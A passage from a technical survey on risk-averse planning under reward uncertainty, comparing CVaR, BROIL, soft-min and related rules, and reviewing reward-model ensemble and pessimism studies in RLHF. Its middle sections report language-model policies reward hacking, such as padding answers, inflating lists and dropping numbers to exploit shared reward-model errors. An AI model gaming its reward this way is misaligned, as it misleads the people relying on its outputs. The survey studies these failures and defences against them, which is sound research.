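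These limits apply to methods that track the risk level. Another method instead tracks the reward earned so far, which determines how far the agent still is from the target σ in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexample doesn't affect this method. In the standard version, the learning signal arrives only at the end of the trajectory. Muni and colleagues rearranged the calculation so that the agent gets a signal at every step, and one training run covers all risk levels.

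All of this work concerns chance outcomes under a known reward function, but the counterexample also applies, with the same arithmetic, when the reward function is uncertain. The two starting states could be two messages from the owner, and the loss of 50 could be the return under 40 per cent of the reward functions that remain after one of the messages. Tracking the earned reward is harder in this setting, because an agent with N candidate reward functions has N running totals instead of one.

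BROIL avoids the problem because its linear program optimizes the whole occupancy at once instead of working backwards. For any policy that depends on the past, there is a policy that depends only on the current state and has the same discounted occupancy, so memory can't improve BROIL's score as long as the agent learns nothing about the reward. If the agent expects evidence about the reward along the way, its best actions depend on that evidence, and the ordinary linear program no longer covers all the useful policies.

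### Entropic risk and discounting

An agent using the soft-min doesn't reverse its choice at the fork. It compares averages of exp(−return/τ), and the eight reward functions under which F and G have the same return add equally to both sides, so the message doesn't change its preference. If the agent knows what it has already earned, that amount factors out of the exponential, so backward planning works as long as the agent doesn't discount future rewards.

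*Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) notes that discounting breaks this consistency. Multiplying a reward by γ^t has the same effect on caution as raising the temperature from τ to τ/γ^t, so the agent plans to be less cautious about later rewards. When that time comes, it evaluates the same rewards at τ again.

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) illustrates this with an example from Jaquette (1976). In every other period, an agent chooses between a risky gamble that gives a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability and a safer one that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 otherwise. The discount factor is ½ and the temperature τ is 1. At the first choice, the soft-min is 0.68 for the risky gamble and 1.10 for the safer one. By the second choice, discounting has reduced the rewards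 to a quarter of their original size, so the effective temperature is 4 and the soft-min is 1.52 for the risky gamble and 1.26 for the safer one. The best plan is to take the safer gamble once and the risky one every time after that, whereas an agent that started afresh at each choice would always take the safer one.

One way to fix this is to change the risk level over time to match the discounting, as *RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) does. The optimal policy is then deterministic but depends on the time. The other way is to apply the soft-min recursively at every step with a fixed temperature, which guarantees an optimal policy that depends only on the current state (*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, 2025). In Jaquette's example, that policy always takes the safer gamble.

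When the reward function is unknown, the reward earned so far differs between candidates, so it no longer factors out. The agent has to multiply each candidate's probability by exp(−reward so far/τ) before planning the rest. With τ = 10, this raises the weight on the second reward function from 0.5 to 0.80 after the first of the two parcels. The robot then has more reason to visit the second door, because doing so offsets its possible loss at the first.

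If the agent averages over chance events before applying the soft-min, as Russel and colleagues do with unknown transitions, it may also want to change its plan after seeing the outcome. For example, after tossing a coin to choose between gravel and turf, a robot that reconsidered would want to toss again, no matter how many times it had already tossed. Russel and colleagues state that the time consistency of entropic risk makes their policy independent of history, but they don't prove this for a rule that combines averaging with the soft-min.

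### Planning for future learning

An agent that expects to learn should account for that learning in its plan. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, do this by adding the whole history to the state. The history determines the posterior at every point, so a policy can specify in advance how to respond to each possible observation. They maximise the static CVaR of the total return, which accounts for both uncertainty about the environment and randomness within it.

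They show that this CVaR equals the expected return against an adversary that can make unfavourable environments more likely, unfavourable outcomes within them more likely, or both. The factors by which the adversary changes these probabilities must multiply to at most 1/(1 − α) along any complete history. The same argument works for an unknown reward function. In the delivery robot's yard, where nothing is random, the adversary can only reweight the posterior, so the result is the CVaR over reward functions used so far.

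Their algorithm searches a tree of possible futures in which the agent, the adversary and chance take turns. One test was a betting game in which the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. The agent doesn't know the probability of winning, which averages 10/11 under its prior. The table gives the average final sum over 2,000 games.

| Planner | Worst 3% of games | Worst 20% | All games |
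|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-adaptive, α = 0.97 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Bayes-adaptive, α = 0.8 | 0.00 | 20.09 | 46.84 |
| Risk-neutral | 0.00 | 17.07 | 59.36 |
| CVaR with the average winning probability, α = 0.97 | 0.00 | 10.45 | 15.72 |

The most cautious planner hardly bets at all. The last planner uses the same α but replaces the prior with its average, so it treats losses as independent. It calculates a 0.8 per cent chance of losing two bets in a row, but the chance is 5 per cent under the full prior, because a lost bet suggests that the game is unfavourable. Treating a fixed unknown as fresh randomness at each step can therefore make an agent take too much risk. The per-step minimum had the opposite effect on the robot with two parcels, making it too cautious.

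Rigter and colleagues built their search on the decomposition by risk level. Hau and colleagues list this search among the methods whose claimed optimality their counterexample refutes, so it may miss the best policy. The results in the table are still valid because they come from simulated games. The search also scales poorly, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task.

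The agent in the betting game learns by winning and losing. A robot with an unknown objective gets no such feedback unless someone provides it, and a cautious rule may discourage it from asking. If the delivery robot spends one step asking about the unfamiliar surface, its return is 9 under nine reward functions and 3 under the tenth. At α = 0.9, the CVaR of asking is 3, while taking the detour without asking guarantees 4, so the robot doesn't ask. At α = 0.8, the CVaR of asking rises to 6, so the robot asks. Under the BROIL objective at α = 0.9, a weight of about 0.19 on the mean is enough to make the robot ask.

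## Whether the tail of the posterior can be trusted: evidence from reward-model ensembles

A cautious agent gets its worst cases from the reward posterior, whatever stage it applies its caution at. Its decisions therefore depend most on the posterior's tail, which is the hardest part to estimate. A risk-neutral agent estimates a mean from all its samples, while CVaR at α = 0.99 uses only the worst 1% of them and a sampled minimum uses only one.

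The tail can mislead an agent in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. It may contain too few samples, the whole posterior may be too narrow or too wide, or the true reward function may lie outside the set of candidates.

### Too few samples

Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for the machine-replacement problem, which left 20 in the tail at α = 0.99. For an exponentially distributed cost with mean 10, the CVaR at that level is about −56, and an estimate from 20 tail samples has a standard error of about 3. With 100 samples in total, the tail contains only one, the standard error rises to about 13, and the estimate is about 4 too optimistic on average.

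Rare catastrophes are harder to estimate. Suppose a disastrous reward function has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so it should make up a tenth of the worst 1 per cent. A set of 2,000 draws contains it twice on average, but 14 per cent of such sets don't contain it, so its estimated contribution to CVaR is zero. Another 14 per cent contain it at least four times, which makes the estimated contribution at least double the right amount.

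Taking more draws solves this problem when each draw needs little compute. For language models, each draw is usually a separately trained reward model, and researchers often train only five. At any α of 0.8 or more, the CVaR of five equally weighted scores is the lowest score, so α = 0.9 and α = 0.99 give the same rule. If one training run in five would produce a model that gives a particular bad response a low score, an ensemble of five has a 33 per cent chance of containing no such model.

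The variance penalty uses all five scores, but five scores also give a poor estimate of the variance. For K models with normally distributed scores, the estimate has a relative standard error of √(2/(K − 1)), the formula behind Hahami and colleagues' figure of 71 per cent for five models. In one case in twenty, the estimated variance is less than a fifth of the true one. Reducing the error to 10 per cent would take 201 models. Optimisation makes this worse because it favours responses with a high average score and little apparent disagreement, and so favours those whose variance is underestimated. Among 12,500 candidate responses, the ensemble would understate the variance at least fivefold for more than 600.

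### A spread that is wrong

A posterior is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies, so that its 90 per cent intervals, for example, contain the true reward 90 per cent of the time. Suppose a normal posterior has half the standard deviation it should have. Its VaR at α = 0.95 lies 1.64 of its own standard deviations below the mean, but only 0.82 of the correct ones, so the true return reaches that level with probability 79 per cent instead of 95. Drawing more samples from this posterior would only make the estimate of the wrong VaR more precise. Brown and Niekum's bounds failed in this way when they assumed the demonstrator was more reliable than it was.

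A designer who knew that the posterior's spread was half what it should be could double it, or raise α to 0.9995 to get the same result. To learn how far off the spread is, she needs cases where she can check the posterior against the truth, and these are by definition scarce in the tail.

### A true reward outside the set

Suppose every sampled reward function scores response A above response B, but the true reward function scores B higher. Any rule that satisfies monotonicity, including the mean, VaR, CVaR and the soft-min, then ranks A above B at every setting. Raising α only moves weight between reward functions that make the same error, and taking more samples from the same posterior doesn't help either.

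New evidence can help, as can a richer class of reward functions or a restriction that doesn't depend on disagreement between the candidates. The usual KL penalty in RLHF is one such restriction, because it keeps the language model close to its starting point even where moving away would raise the score from every reward model.

### Five reward models instead of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles in a simulation where they knew the true reward. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In the noisy version of the experiment, Coste and colleagues reversed 25 per cent of the labels, because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

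They trained each ensemble of five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, using models of 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. For each response, they combined the five scores using the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty. They optimised the responses of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model with either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score.

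With the 44-million-parameter models and n up to 12,500, all three rules improved the final gold reward over a single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. Much of the benefit therefore came from using an ensemble, whichever rule was applied. Caution helped further when the labels were noisy, since the gold reward eventually fell as n grew under the mean but not under the two cautious rules.

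The cautious rules had a clearer advantage under PPO. The table shows how often the gold model scored the final responses above those from single reward models when 25 per cent of the labels were wrong. The ranges are standard deviations across the five single models.

| Reward models and optimiser | Mean of five (%) | Mean minus half the variance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million, best-of-n | 57.7 ± 1.4 | 61.3 ± 1.4 |
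| 7 million, PPO | 50.8 ± 3.4 | 59.0 ± 3.7 |
| 1.3 billion, best-of-n | 72.3 ± 1.0 | 73.8 ± 0.8 |
| 1.3 billion, PPO | 56.2 ± 3.5 | 63.1 ± 3.2 |

The reason seems to be that the policy trained on the models' mean reward was moving towards responses that some of the models overrated. During PPO with noisy labels, the variance across the five models' rewards grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised their mean, but only by about 20 per cent under a variance penalty.

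Under PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty prevented over-optimisation only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01), which did not notably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

The simulation favors ensembles in one respect, because the gold model both generated the labels and scored the results, so any quirk in its scoring counted as correct. Real annotators have biases that every model in an ensemble can learn and exaggerate.

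### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used preferences from human annotators, without adding artificial noise, for two of their three tasks: summarising online posts and acting as a helpful assistant. For the third task, writing factually consistent summaries, they used labels for single texts. For each task they trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), with five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model trained on the same data and with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data.

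The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. Those with 3 billion parameters, for instance, got 71.4 per cent of summary comparisons right, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Test accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how much reward models will disagree under optimisation.

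Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked best. On the summarisation task with best-of-n sampling, outputs selected by the mean reward of such an ensemble beat the initial model's in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 87.3 per cent for the mean of five models that shared a pretraining run and an average of 85.3 per cent for single models. Coste and colleagues used the less diverse kind of ensemble, in which all members started from the same pretrained model.

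In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the cautious rules had little advantage over the mean. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was worse than the other rules overall. The cautious rules came out slightly ahead only with the smaller reward models on summarisation. These results probably differ from Coste and colleagues' partly because Eisenstein and colleagues chose among at most 64 responses, not 12,500, so their search had fewer chances to find a response that one model badly overrated. Their labels may also have been less noisy.

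No decision rule could have prevented the most visible failures, because all the members made the same mistakes. In the annotators' data, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected assistant responses contained lists. After training, the share was about 50 per cent for the ensemble and for three of its members. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made errors easier to avoid.

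Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but understate it far from the training data. There, all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so they don't disagree and the agent gets no warning where it most needs one.

As a judge, PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did, probably because that model shared training data with the ensemble and therefore some of its errors.

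### Spread that comes from people

A reward model can also predict a whole distribution of scores. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024), by Dorka, does this with quantile regression, so that training can target a low quantile instead of the average. To learn the τ-quantile of a rating, the model minimises a loss that weights each unit of underestimation by τ and each unit of overestimation by 1 − τ. At τ = 0.1, an overestimate adds nine times as much to the loss as an underestimate of the same size, so the best prediction is the value that only a tenth of ratings fall below.

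The resulting distribution is not a reward posterior. Suppose a thousand people rate a response, and 800 give it 5 while 200 give it 1. The average is 4.2, with a standard error of only 0.05, but the 0.1-quantile is 1, and more ratings would not raise it. If everyone gives another response 4, a rule based on the 0.1-quantile selects that response, while a rule based on uncertainty about the average selects the first.

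Distributional preference learning (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) also predicts a spread of rewards, to account for "hidden context", which includes differences between annotators that are missing from the reward model's input. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, classes this spread as aleatoric. Maximising a low quantile of such a distribution protects the minority who dislike a response. That may be a good aim, but it is a choice about whose preferences count, and it doesn't protect against gaps in the training data.

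### Checking the spread directly

Some newer work tests the uncertainty estimates themselves. *RewardUQ* compares four methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model
- an ensemble of 8 low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights throughout the model
- dropout, which makes 20 predictions from one model with different features switched off at random
- a Bayesian linear layer, with an uncertainty estimate of the same form as AdvPO's

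The researchers used language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three preference datasets, the largest with about 273,000 comparisons. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. A model counted as confident when its reward intervals for the two responses in a comparison didn't overlap. The main score rises when a model is confident and right, and falls when it is confident and wrong.

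The Bayesian linear layer did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets. The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million comparisons, than when it was a general-purpose model. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, so they may have understated how well these methods can work.

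Calibration looked good on average. In the two models that the paper examines most closely, predicted preference probabilities were within 0.1 of the observed frequencies, and the error of the confidence bounds was below 0.01. But the error measure for the bounds penalises an upper bound only when it is too low, so an interval from 0 to 1 would get a perfect score. The measure also averages over groups of comparisons, which can hide a few large errors. In one configuration, where the small-network ensemble used a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters, the bounds became much less reliable.

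The scale of the uncertainty also differs between methods. *RewardUQ* sets the intervals at plus or minus two standard deviations for the small-network ensemble and dropout, but plus or minus half a standard deviation for the Bayesian layer. If those choices are right, a variance penalty tuned for one method could be wrong by a factor of 16 for another. *RewardUQ* also uses Eisenstein and colleagues' centring term, because differences between the members' zero points would otherwise inflate an ensemble's spread.

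The comparison measured uncertainty on a fixed set of responses, without training a policy, but the danger comes from responses that a policy finds by searching for high rewards.

### A calibrated interval for each response

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, add a calibration step to quantile regression. Their reward model divides the possible ratings of a response into bands that should be equally likely. They set aside 20 per cent of the training data for calibration. For each response in this set, they take the narrowest band, then the narrowest block of two adjacent bands, and so on, until the block contains the actual rating. They then find the number of bands that is enough for 90 per cent of the set. The narrowest block of that many adjacent bands is the 90 per cent interval for a new response. If there are 20 bands, a perfectly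 calibrated model would need about 18, and an overconfident one would need more.

This technique, called conformal prediction, guarantees the coverage without assuming a particular distribution, provided that new responses resemble those in the calibration set. Policy training breaks that condition because it moves the language model towards new kinds of responses. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shifts of this kind may make the intervals unreliable.

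They use the interval's width to adjust GRPO's comparisons between responses to the same prompt. In their example, the reward model gives a padded, repetitive response a score of 20 and a concise, helpful one a score of 8, and the average of the group of four is 9. GRPO standardises these scores, so the padded response gets an advantage of +1.66 and the helpful one −0.15. The new method subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores. It standardises with the square root of what remains, the signal variance, and then multiplies each advantage by

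signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of this response)

where a wide interval means a large noise variance.

This weight is always positive, so it can shrink an advantage but can't reverse its sign. Suppose the padded response has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have 1 each. The padded response's advantage falls to about +0.40. The helpful one's becomes −0.22, slightly more negative than before, because the smaller divisor enlarges it by more than its weight of about 0.95 shrinks it. It stays negative because the method still compares the response with an average that the padded one has inflated. The policy therefore still learns to favor the padded response over the helpful one, though more slowly. Taking the minimum or applying a variance penalty could lower the padded response's score below the helpful one's.

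Pan and colleagues tested the intervals on three datasets of rated responses. They selected the half of each test set with the narrowest intervals and measured how much of the variation in ratings the model explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best earlier method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
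| Pan and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The ensemble did only slightly better than picking responses at random, which is more evidence that disagreement between reward models only weakly predicts their errors. Pan and colleagues conclude that their method also reduces reward hacking, but they report results only for predictions on fixed datasets. They leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

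### A single pessimistic reward model

Pessimism doesn't require an ensemble. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, take an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimise

(reward of the best-of-n response − reward of a reference response) + c × prediction loss

where the prediction loss measures how badly the model explains the recorded preferences, and c is its weight. At each step, the algorithm generates up to 128 responses, finds the one that the current reward model likes best, and lowers its score relative to the reference. If the preference data support the high score, lowering it increases the prediction loss. If the score came from extrapolation, it can fall at little cost. The result is close to the worst-case reward function in Zhan and colleagues' planning method, but in a form that ordinary training can use.

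Xu and colleagues tested this on summarisation, using 1 billion parameters each for the policy and the reward model. A 32-billion-parameter language model compared the PPO-trained policy's summaries with ones written by people. The table shows how often it preferred the policy's summary.

| Reward model | With KL penalty (%) | Without KL penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 | 7.2 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0 | 40.8 |

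Without the KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse, but the pessimistic one didn't. An ordinary reward model with the penalty did almost as well as the best pessimistic policy, so on this task pessimism mainly replaced the KL penalty as a safeguard. Using both was worse than using either alone, which suggests that combining forms of caution can make a policy too cautious.

The pessimistic policy scored highly even though its KL divergence from the initial model was 114.0, compared with 9.2 for the ordinary reward model with the penalty. A large departure from the initial model therefore isn't necessarily harmful. Pessimism also raised the win rate in best-of-n sampling from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent at n = 64.

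In a second task, the policy had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. One model supplied both the preference labels and the final scores, so the true reward was known. The pessimistic method scored 98.3, against 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model.

Xu and colleagues prove that their method competes with any best-of-n policy that the data cover well, provided that the reward model can represent the true reward function. If people care about something that the model can't detect, or if the data favour a flaw such as padding, nothing in the fine-tuning pushes the score down.

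### Pessimism across an ensemble of language models

DPO also over-optimises. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, address this with an ensemble of language models. They split the preference data into L separate parts and train one set of adapters on each with a variant of DPO. After correcting for each member's zero point, the ensemble gives each response the lowest probability that any member assigns to it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Since DPO treats a policy's probabilities as an implicit reward, this amounts to using the minimum reward across the ensemble.

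Suppose two members give three responses these probabilities, and ignore the correction:

| Response | First member | Second member | Average | Lowest, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The average favours A, to which only the first member gives a high probability. The pessimistic ensemble favours B, on which the members agree. To generate a response without listing every possible one, the ensemble takes a proposal from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives it, divided by the proposer's own. This takes about 1.7 proposals per response here, and more when the members disagree more. A faster version applies the minimum to each token instead of the whole response.

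Barla and colleagues trained models with 7, 8 and 34 billion parameters and compared each with its starting point on AlpacaEval 2, a set of instructions. With DPO, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models improved for a few passes through the data and then got considerably worse. With the faster version of the ensemble, they improved and then held steady. This version used two members for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for the 8-billion-parameter one. At its best point, the Llama model trained with the ensemble beat the initial model in 76.1 per cent of comparisons, compared with 70.7 and 69.7 per cent for two other methods designed to prevent over-optimisation. With Mistral, the ensemble reached 87.2 per cent and the other two methods reached 82.8 and 72.4 per cent.

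Adding more members made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each member then had less data. In any ensemble that splits its data, adding members samples the tail better but makes each member a worse estimate. Coste and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every member all the data, but this made the members more alike.

The theory doesn't cover ensembles as small as these. It applies to problems with a finite list of prompts and responses, and it requires at least 3.5 log(XA²/δ) members, where X is the number of prompts, A the number of responses and δ the allowed chance of failure. Even ten prompts, ten responses and δ = 0.05 would require 35 members. With only two or three members, the lowest implicit reward isn't guaranteed to be below the true one. The members also all start from the same language model and learn from the same pool of judgements, so they can share errors,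 as Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models did.

The main experiments compare the pessimistic ensemble with single models, not with an ensemble that averages its members, so they can't separate the effect of caution from that of combining several models. Averaging alone accounted for most of the improvement in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n tests, and it may account for some of the stability here.

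## How to set and adjust the risk level

Even with a reliable posterior, someone has to choose how cautious the agent should be. VaR and CVaR use α, BROIL adds the mixing weight λ, the soft-min uses the temperature τ, and an ambiguity set has a radius. These parameters are on different scales, so the table shows the values at which the delivery robot takes the careful shortcut across the yard. With more caution it takes the detour, and with less it takes the ordinary shortcut.

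| Rule | Values that lead to the careful shortcut |
|---|---|
| CVaR alone | α from 0.125 to 0.25 |
| BROIL with α = 0.9 | λ from 0.963 to 0.984 |
| Soft-min | τ from 23.9 to 218.6 |
| KL ball | radius from 0.0011 to 0.0056 |
| Wasserstein set | radius from 0.071 to 0.167 |

Here, all of these rules except the soft-min make the robot act as if the tenth reward function were more probable than 0.1. The robot takes the careful shortcut when the inflated probability is between 0.114 and 0.133. An owner who knew how much she wanted to inflate that probability could work out the other four settings from it.

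### Convention and the stakes of the task

Many researchers, including Brown and colleagues, use a conventional level, usually an α between 0.9 and 0.99, but conventions differ between fields. In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021) describe averaging over the worst quarter of outcomes (α = 0.75) as common in their work on known rewards.

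Using a conventional risk level keeps results comparable and stops researchers from picking whichever level makes their method look best. But it can imply a trade-off that few people would choose knowingly. At the conventional α = 0.9, the delivery robot takes the detour once the tenth reward function's penalty exceeds about 0.67 per step on the surface, while a risk-neutral robot does so at about 6.7. The conventional level therefore gives a harm with a one-in-ten probability ten times the weight that a risk-neutral robot gives it.

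In real applications, Brown and colleagues would adapt the risk level to the stakes. They consider CVaR alone sensible for driving or medicine, but want to give expected return some weight when a robot vacuums office carpets. However, a reward function should already reflect how bad a crash is. If the reward is −10,000 for a crash and −1 for a scratched floor, a risk-neutral car is already much more careful than a risk-neutral vacuum cleaner, and raising the car's α counts the difference twice. Adapting the risk level to the stakes is easier to justify when the rewards don't contain this information. Brown and colleagues scale every sampled weight vector to length 1, which removes any difference in overall scale between the car's rewards and the vacuum cleaner's, so only the risk level can account for it.

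### Choosing from a frontier

With BROIL, the user can choose between results instead of settings by picking a point on the efficient frontier, the curve of mean return against CVaR.

The agent will give up as much as λ/(1 − λ) units of CVaR for one more unit of mean return, which is 9 units at λ = 0.9 and 99 at λ = 0.99. In the yard at α = 0.9, switching from the detour to the careful shortcut loses 26 units of CVaR per unit of mean return gained, and switching from the careful shortcut to the shortcut loses 62. The owner may have no opinion about λ, but she can probably decide whether an extra half point on average is worth a worst case of −9 instead of 4.

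She may not need the plot. In the red and white grid, the whole range of λ produced only a few distinct policies, so a person could watch each one and pick the behaviour she liked.

The frontier still depends on the posterior and on an α that someone chose before drawing it. If no sampled reward function penalises the surface, the shortcut looks best on both axes. Brown and colleagues also warn that a policy robust under the posterior may not match people's intuitions about safe behaviour, which is another reason to show users the behaviour as well as the numbers.

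### A required guarantee

When an outside party sets a standard, the designer can treat it as a constraint. She sets a minimum return and the probability of reaching it, and the agent maximises its mean return among the policies that meet this requirement. Russel and colleagues' constrained agent works this way, but its constraint uses the soft-min instead of a percentile.

Suppose the yard's owner requires a return of at least −10 with 95 per cent probability. The careful shortcut meets this requirement, unlike the ordinary shortcut, and has a higher mean return than the detour, so the robot takes the careful shortcut. If she requires at least 0, the robot takes the detour. If she requires at least 5, no route qualifies, and the robot should get more information before it crosses.

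An insurer or a hospital can supply a minimum return more easily than a value of λ. However, the minimum is meaningful only if the rewards have a known zero and unit. A percentile constraint also does not limit how bad the remaining 5 per cent can be, so a limit on CVaR is safer when losses could be extreme.

The right probability α depends on how many agents rely on the guarantee. If a company sells 1,000 robots that each learned from a different owner, a 95 per cent guarantee allows about 50 failures. If all 1,000 share one posterior, the same guarantee allows a 5 per cent chance that they all fail together, and the company may want a much higher α.

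### Tuning against a trusted reward

A designer can also try several settings and keep the one that scores best under a reward they trust. Javed and colleagues used very different settings for the three tasks in which PG-BROIL learned from preferences. The last column of the table gives λ(1 − α) + (1 − λ), the share of the total weight that falls on the worst 1 − α of the posterior.

| Task | α | λ | Weight on the tail |
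|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot | 0.95 | 0.8 | 24% |
| Boxing | 0.9 | 0.3 | 73% |
| Reacher | 0.9 | 0.15 | 87% |

For TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report the results for the best λ. They don't explain the choice for Reacher. To find the best λ, they had to score the policies on the true task, for example by counting hits in Boxing. An agent that is uncertain about its reward can't do this, and if it could, it wouldn't need a cautious rule. The experiments therefore show that a good λ existed, but not that anyone could have found it in advance. Choosing the best λ also favours PG-BROIL over the risk-neutral agent, which has no λ to tune, although the gap in TrashBot is too large to explain this way.

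Tuning the risk level is more legitimate when a person watches the trained policies in simulation and picks one. Her choice is new evidence about the reward, so the agent should also use it to update its posterior over reward functions.

In language-model training, a trusted evaluation may be impractical to run at every update but still practical for tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest setting the initial radius of their ambiguity set with a pilot study. The initial model answers a small set of prompts, the learned and gold reward models both score the answers, and the total gap between their scores becomes the initial radius. They then tune the remaining settings on held-out prompts that the gold model scores.

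The gold model never takes part in the policy updates, but it labelled the 20,000 pairs of responses used to fine-tune the learned reward model, and its scores showed when each method peaked during training. The paper describes only one held-out set, of 512 prompts, so the same prompts were probably used for both tuning and the reported results. If the gold model stands for human judges, each of these uses would require human judgments in a real application.

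### A value fixed by theory

RLHF usually penalizes the KL divergence from the initial model with a weight β (here not the confidence in a demonstrator). Hahami and colleagues propose setting the soft-min's temperature τ equal to this β, so that τ needs no tuning. The variance penalty then has a weight of 1/(2β).

With a known reward r, the best policy multiplies the initial model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. When several reward models disagree, setting τ = β amounts to using the harmonic mean of their multipliers, while averaging their rewards amounts to using the geometric mean. If two models give a response multipliers of 4 and 1, the harmonic mean is 1.6 and the geometric mean is 2.

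However, the neatness of setting τ equal to β is no reason to expect it to give the right amount of caution. Hahami and colleagues say they tie the two parameters for simplicity, and that the two have distinct roles and "need not coincide". They also mention a more general version, τ = cβ, where c represents the desired pessimism, but someone then has to choose c.

The tie can also work against the designer's intentions. If she lowers β because she trusts the reward model and wants the policy to move further from its starting point, the tied rule makes the agent trust the reward model less. The rule may also demand far more caution than people use in practice. Coste and colleagues subtracted half the variance and found that a KL coefficient of 0.01 worked well in their experiments. With β = 0.01, the tied rule would subtract 50 times the variance.

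Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned variance weight may compensate for a miscalibrated posterior. A weight fixed by theory can't compensate, so it needs a more accurate posterior.

### Converting between α and τ

For a normal return distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, we can convert α into τ exactly. Let φ be the standard normal density and z the α-quantile. Since −φ(x) is the integral of xφ(x), the average of a standard normal variable over its worst 1 − α share is −φ(z)/(1 − α). Writing k for φ(z)/(1 − α), the two scores are

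CVaR = μ − ks
soft-min = μ − s²/(2τ)

and they are equal when τ = s/(2k). The same method works for a KL ball. Its worst expected return is the highest value of μ − s²/(2τ) − τε over all τ, which is μ − s√(2ε), so the matching radius is ε = k²/2.

| α | k | Matching τ | Matching KL radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.63s | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 1.27 | 0.39s | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 1.75 | 0.28s | 1.54 |
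| 0.95 | 2.06 | 0.24s | 2.13 |
| 0.99 | 2.67 | 0.19s | 3.55 |

A given α corresponds to the same KL radius for every normal distribution, but the matching τ depends on the standard deviation s, so it can differ between policies. Suppose a designer matches τ to α = 0.9 for a policy with a standard deviation of 8, which gives τ ≈ 2.3. She then uses this τ to compare a policy with mean 7 and standard deviation 2 to one with mean 10 and standard deviation 4. The policy with mean 7 scores higher under CVaR, by 3.5 to 3.0, but the other scores higher under the soft-min, by 6.5 to 6.1.

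The conversion also fails when the return distribution is skewed. The delivery robot's shortcut has a standard deviation of 15, so at α = 0.8 the formula gives τ ≈ 5.4. The resulting soft-min is −27.7, which is below the CVaR of −15. Matching the CVaR would require τ ≈ 11.4. At α = 0.9 the formula gives τ ≈ 4.3 and a soft-min of −30.2, which is above the CVaR of −40. No positive temperature can match that CVaR, because −40 is the lowest return and the soft-min is always above it.

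A designer can instead match the two rules on a decision that she understands. In the yard, both rules rate the detour and the careful shortcut equally when α = 0.25 and τ = 23.9. But this match doesn't extend to the choice between the two shortcuts, which the rules rate equally when α = 0.125 and τ = 218.6, so α is halved while τ increases about ninefold.

### Changing the level with the situation

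Schubert and colleagues argue that no fixed risk level suits all conditions. They study agents with known rewards, so the risk comes from the environment. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a gap in a field of lava while the wind sometimes turned it. They computed action values for a light south wind, then tested CVaR policies with different α levels in other winds, with 100 runs for each.

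| Wind | Best α | Failures at the best α | Average over all α | Failures at the worst α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light south | 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strong south | 0.5 | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Light north | 0.9 | 22% | 27% | 33% |
| Light east | 0.1 | 34% | 44% | 49% |

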